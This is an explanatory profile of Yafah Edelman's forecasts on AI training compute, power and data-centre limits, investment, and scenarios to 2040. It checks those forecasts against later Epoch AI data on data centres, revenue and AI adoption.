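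There is some evidence that models learn from other models' judgements, which is close to self-correction. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models, according to Axios. Epoch also considers it plausible that large models generate training data for smaller ones. The other routes are harder to judge. Training on images has become normal, but we can't infer from this how much text the images replace, and companies say little about how often they repeat data or how much private data they use.

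### Power and the need to keep chips together

Edelman took the limits on training from communication and electricity more seriously than those from data. In 2023 she criticised the common view that AI training is easy to divide among any number of chips. She compared the main ways of dividing it to two kinds of factory.

Placing different layers on different chips works like an assembly line. Processing several batches of data at once lets the chips get more done, but each batch still has to pass through every layer, so updates to the model hardly get faster. The number of layers also limits how many stages the work can be split into, and that number grows slowly.

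Splitting up the data or a single layer is more like a group of workers building one item together. This makes updates faster, but each chip has to coordinate with more others as the number of chips grows. Suppose 1,024 chips each hold a number and need the total. If each chip adds its number and passes the result to the next, finding the total takes 1,023 steps, though each chip only exchanges data with its neighbours. If the chips combine their results in pairs, finding the total takes only ten rounds, but some of the data has to travel between distant parts of the cluster.

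Communication becomes harder and uses more energy over longer distances. Edelman therefore expected developers to keep each cluster within a small area, which would concentrate its demand for power and make it hard to cool. She estimated that AI clusters at the time needed power in the low tens of megawatts. Some of the experts she consulted thought a single cluster could need gigawatts within five years. Their estimate assumed that a developer would spend around $100 billion on one cluster, which she called "quite the extrapolation".

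The first data center to reach a gigawatt did so about three years after Edelman wrote. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment in November 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, five years after Edelman wrote.

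It is less clear whether power will stop this growth. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculated that a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Its summary predicted that power would limit growth first, followed by chip manufacturing. In December 2025 Edelman was less concerned about power in an article with Anson Ho, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises as "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think."

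Developers have found ways to avoid waiting for the grid. xAI ran its Memphis cluster on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, so a company can afford to pay extra for it to get its chips working sooner.

Developers could also spread one run over several sites. In October 2025 Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described how a 10-gigawatt run might work across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. They still thought developers would probably build single sites of several gigawatts first. This supports Edelman's point about distance, but suggests that distance is more an inconvenience than a hard limit.

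### Finding data centres from space

Edelman suggested that governments or researchers could find large training runs anywhere in the world by their concentrated heat. A run continues day and night for months, so the site should appear in infrared satellite images as a steady, bright spot. Some aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, but they also take in and send out large amounts of material, which should distinguish them. Bitcoin miners often run only when there is surplus electricity, so their heat should be less constant.

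She tried the idea on a satellite picture of a data centre and found a bright spot. She couldn't tell how much of it was heat and how much was the light grey roof, and sharper images would have cost $250.

The data centre research that she later contributed to at Epoch uses satellites differently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching for cooling equipment, mostly in ordinary images and occasionally in thermal imagery from drones. Large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on roofs, while commercial images are sharp enough to count the cooling fans.

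Epoch then estimates the power available to the computers:

computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies produce. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch calculates the number of chips from a site's power supply and the likely type of chip, then expresses their combined speed as an equivalent number of H100s.

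The estimates are not always this close. Epoch believes 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for the Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

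The method also uses cooling equipment to estimate how much computing a site could do, which is different from what Edelman proposed to detect. A company may use the site to train one model, run experiments or answer users, and Epoch AI points out that the site's buildings may not even share a network. Steady heat could at least confirm that the chips were busy, but a site that answers users around the clock might look much like one training a model.

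Epoch AI's research is useful for checking Edelman's growth forecast. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months, growing 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient. This is also why xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts, can be the largest site by computing capacity even though New Carlisle has more power.

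If companies keep their training runs the same length and use the same share of their largest site for them, training compute should grow about as fast as these sites, which is slightly faster than Edelman predicted. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is at the bottom of her range. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the world total for a while if they took a larger share.

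Construction may slow the growth of training runs. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from breaking ground to reaching one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch expected the Fairwater Wisconsin data center to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it had moved its estimate to the second quarter of 2028.

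## What does she expect by 2040, and how have her forecasts fared?

Slower growth in training compute is the first step in a longer forecast that Edelman and Sevilla worked out in their 2025 conversation. They called it a "modal" scenario, meaning they picked the most likely outcome at each step, and they left out how governments might respond. In this scenario, companies keep scaling up AI quickly until 2030. By about 2035 AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and by about 2038 there are at least a hundred million robots. Edelman said that by 2040 "my forecasting fails".

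Epoch AI's published transcript mostly omits the speakers' names, though the context often shows who is talking. Where it doesn't, the views below are presented as joint.

### From 2030 to 2040

Edelman expected that by 2030 AI agents would do simple computer tasks cheaply and reliably. She also thought people might have stopped writing code by then, though engineers would still decide what to build and how to test it. Sevilla expected AI to have solved at least one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with experts guiding it. He thought AI companies could double their revenue every year, reaching several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030, and that this could raise American economic growth from 2% a year to 4%.

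When Sevilla asked when AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks, Edelman gave her usual answer of 2035, with a 90% confidence interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla said 2034. He expected training runs in 2030 to use a thousand times more compute than those of 2025, and guessed that the remaining tasks would need about another hundredfold increase, which might take until 2034. But a hundredfold increase in four years means growth of 3.2 times a year, which is faster than the 2.5 to 3 times that Edelman expected even before 2030, and both of them thought scaling would get harder after 2030. Edelman said she had put about as much effort into her date as he had into his.

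They thought the economy might then grow by 10% a year. Sevilla did not expect faster growth without robots, because only about 30% of Americans' working time goes on tasks that someone could do entirely remotely. Edelman was less sure that the need for robots would limit growth, since AI researchers might find ways to make them much cheaper. She also expected job losses and falling wages to make AI a dominant election issue before 2030. She cited how quickly Congress passed a stimulus of several trillion dollars during the Covid pandemic as a sign of how strongly governments might react.

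A modal scenario can differ a lot from a median forecast, which is the date a forecaster considers as likely to be too early as too late. Sevilla said his median might be a decade later than the scenario, because he could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Edelman thought her gap was smaller, though her interval extends eight years before 2035 and ten or fifteen years after it.

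### Investment and the 10^29 FLOP run

Edelman's forecast depends on how much money investors are willing to risk. She argued that they don't know whether AI deserves billions or trillions of dollars, and that guessing too high would be ruinous. So they look at current results and assume that growth will continue for another year or two. Sevilla turned this into a rule that he called "Yafah Math", and she accepted it as very approximate:

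yearly investment ≈ 10 × yearly AI revenue

Under the rule, each tenfold expansion of infrastructure also takes a year longer than the one before. The first takes one year, the second two and the third three, so a thousandfold expansion takes six years and a ten-thousandfold expansion takes ten. Annual growth falls from 10-fold in the first stage to 3.2-fold in the second and 2.2-fold in the third.

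This was her biggest disagreement with GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. In GATE, investors weigh the probabilities of future outcomes, so they may spend enormous sums early if the eventual payoff is large enough. Edelman thought a multiple of current revenue better matched how investors actually behave. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion, which by her rule would justify investment of more than $1 trillion a year. Money on that scale may be harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026, after which they would need to draw on savings or outside funding.

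Both expected someone to carry out a training run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. If this is a thousand times larger than the runs of 2025, those runs used about 10^26 FLOP, and the time needed is:

years = ln 1,000 ÷ ln (growth per year)

This gives 4.3 years at 5 times a year, 6.3 years at 3 times and 7.5 years at 2.5 times. Counting from September 2025, only the fastest rate gets there before the end of 2030. To get there by then at Edelman's slower rates, the largest runs would have needed to use between 3 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP by the time of the conversation.

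If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, as reported, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from the model's release in September 2026 to reach 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. That is the top of Edelman's range. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a 10^29 FLOP run would come in late 2031.

### Robots, research and intelligence

Edelman and Sevilla said that how fast the world changes after 2035 would depend on how quickly companies can build robots, how much extra research labour speeds up technology, and how much is gained by making AI more intelligent than people.

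Edelman believed that a humanoid robot cost between $100,000 and $1 million in 2025 and was still worse than a human worker. At $100,000 each, $100 billion would buy a million robots. If those proved useful, she imagined companies spending $1 trillion and then $10 trillion, enough for 100 million robots. Her three years between 2035 and 2038 come from this growth in spending. Her argument is strongest if early robots can help build later ones. Sevilla doubted that investors would prepare early enough, and compared the task to building up the car industry. He put world production at 100,000 cars a year, but it is actually in the tens of millions. The higher figure makes producing 100 million robots look more achievable, though carmakers took decades to reach that scale.

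She also suggested that people could do some of the work expected of robots. An AI could watch through a phone camera and show an untrained worker what to do, which would let many more people do skilled manual jobs. Sevilla thought this might raise robot production by 50%, but not much more, because factories would still have the same number of machines.

Edelman thought automation could increase the number of researchers a thousandfold. She first said this might advance technology by a decade or two very quickly. When Sevilla objected, she revised her estimate to perhaps three years on average, with a decade in some fields. The gain depends largely on whether researchers can usefully run experiments in parallel. In her example, if each experiment yields a few bits of information, running a million at once might only be like going through the cycle of experiment and improvement six or seven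 times faster.

Philip Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, later argued against assuming large gains from adding researchers. According to the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell argues that people can divide and recombine research only to a limited extent, which could delay or prevent a technological singularity. If he is right, a thousandfold increase in researchers could achieve much less than Edelman hoped.

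Edelman was most uncertain about the returns to greater intelligence. Sevilla imagined replacing everyone with copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and guessed that the world would move perhaps twice as fast, but not a hundred times as fast. Edelman agreed, but didn't know to what extent smarter AI would speed up the development of even smarter AI.

### Why faster scenarios get more of her attention

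That feedback depends on where algorithmic progress comes from. In the modal scenario, researchers find better methods mainly by running many experiments, some of them very large, so more researchers would not help much without more chips. If growth in compute fell to a tenth of its current speed, algorithmic progress would too. A shortage of chips would therefore slow AI both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

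Evidence about OpenAI gives this some support. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of the company's R&D compute in 2024, leaving much of it for experiments and other research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when new security rules restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, though this does not show how much they learned from them.

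Edelman's forecast would change completely if good ideas mattered more than experiments. Algorithmic progress would then matter much more than compute, and a small group of researchers could compete without enormous sums of money. Edelman thought automating AI research under those conditions would lead to superintelligence almost immediately. She said the ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would then look basically correct.

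She put the chance of these faster outcomes below 50%, but spent a lot of time on them because she thought her work could make the most difference there. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, since a less likely outcome can matter more if people have little time to prepare, but her focus on these outcomes doesn't make them more likely. She was more sympathetic to economists who would find 10% growth absurdly high than to AI researchers who would find it absurdly low.

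Another reason Edelman recorded a baseline was that she expected AI to look far more impressive within two years, even if progress was slower than in the scenario. She thought this would tempt people to conclude that the fastest forecasts were right.

### The forecasts that have come due

Edelman said she "would not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, within five years. Fourteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent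 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, which is close to what Sevilla had imagined for a famous problem by 2030. Edelman's remark is hard to score because she gave no probability, but the scenario had mathematics progressing too slowly. AI use in everyday mathematical research has also grown quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

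Her forecast about code has come true at the leading AI companies, where AI writes most of it. Elsewhere, AI does a smaller share of the work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 57% of American workers who design computer systems or software used AI for that task, but only 10% said it did most or all of the work. The task includes more than writing code, so these figures also fit her view that engineers would still have plenty to do.

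She and Sevilla disagreed about whether people would keep checking the code. She expected reviewers to stop once they kept finding that the AI was right, while he thought companies would worry about software that nobody understood. So far people are still involved. At OpenAI, researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

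In February 2026 Edelman and Emberson projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in annualised revenue by the middle of the year if trends continued. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue had grown 10-fold a year since reaching $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. The pair warned that Anthropic's growth might be slowing, since it had been only 7-fold a year since July 2025.

The projection was right. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. But Anthropic's growth had sped up. From $9 billion at the start of the year, growth of 10 times a year would have taken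 it to only about $34 billion by the end of July.

The two companies also count revenue differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion in October. The earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If the same ratio held in the summer, OpenAI's $40 billion would have been $56 billion by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic would still have been ahead, but by much less. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had reached $81 billion by November and had warned in its filing that growth may slow. Even without the adjustment, the two companies' combined revenue has grown about twice as fast as Sevilla's yearly doubling would require.

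Progress towards automating all cognitive work is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises Epoch's tests of AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. In October 2026 the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. In November none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. These results rule out the very start of Edelman's interval only if nothing changes in 2027, and they are weak evidence about 2035.

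### How quickly people take up AI

Edelman was already arguing in 2023, in a LessWrong post as YafahEdelman, that people would adopt AI quickly. She wrote that if OpenAI released a much more capable GPT-5 the next day, it would soon affect people's everyday lives. Programmers would describe a feature and the AI would build it, and she would ask a chatbot to explain research instead of searching on Google.

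A commenter replied that this might be true for her, but that readers of an AI forum were nothing like the average American, who had only a vague idea of what ChatGPT was and would not notice a difference for years, possibly decades. Edelman offered to bet that within a year most Americans would be using language models at least as capable as GPT-3.5, "directly or indirectly", at least once a month. The commenter asked whether an AI feature in Google Search would count, and agreed with her prediction if it did, but did not think a better search engine would change anyone's life. There is no sign that anyone took the bet.

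She would probably have lost if only direct use counted. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that this share more than doubled among adults between 2023 and February 2026, so it must have been below half in 2023. Epoch AI found that even in March 2026, only about half of adults had used any AI service in the past week. Indirect use is much harder to measure, because people may not know that a search result came from a language model.

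The March figure comes from a poll of 2,021 adults that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Epoch, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Ipsos recruits its panel by postal address, so the sample is not limited to people who chose to join online. In that poll, 8% of adults used AI on at least six days a week. Edelman and her colleagues Amreeta Das and Caroline Falkman Olsson reported that the share was 19% by August. The increase is far too large to be sampling error.

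Epoch has since changed its questions, so this comparison is hard to extend. In the October poll of 2,015 adults, the highest answer was "5 or more days" instead of separate answers for six and seven, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). The poll also defined an AI service as a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude, so it would miss much of the indirect use that Edelman wanted to include in her bet.

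Use is also very uneven. Das, Edelman and Falkman Olsson examined 8.3 million ChatGPT messages from 5,000 Americans. The median active user sent 14 messages a month in 2023 and 36 in 2025, but the top tenth of users sent 63% of all prompts. The sample includes only people who were still using ChatGPT in 2026, so it leaves out those who tried ChatGPT and gave up.

The same three researchers surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1% of workers. Epoch AI notes that replacing people on some tasks does not necessarily mean replacing them in their jobs. About one in six tasks done with AI's help took longer than before.

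These polls support Edelman over the commenter, who suggested that adoption would take decades. In 2025 she made the stronger claim that people would adopt new AI abilities within a year or two, and perhaps within months. The rapid rise in near-daily use is some evidence for that claim, but four out of five adults still did not use AI that often, and workers mostly used it for parts of a task.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

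Adoption has been much faster among the people who build AI. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (October 2026), Edelman and Emberson analysed OpenAI researchers' use of agents that write and run code. They valued this use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. They fitted trends whose growth rate could change at certain dates, and found that use had recently been doubling about once a month.

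OpenAI had published the underlying measurements in September. At the start of the year the median researcher used coding agents only modestly, but by mid-August the figure was more than $600 a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. (OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and support staff.)

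This measures how much researchers use the agents, and research itself could speed up much less. An agent can run up a large bill by repeating failed attempts, and list prices may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had more compute available, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI says research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest, because people still set priorities and other steps become bottlenecks. The doubling can't continue for long, because after another year at that rate the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million of computing a day.
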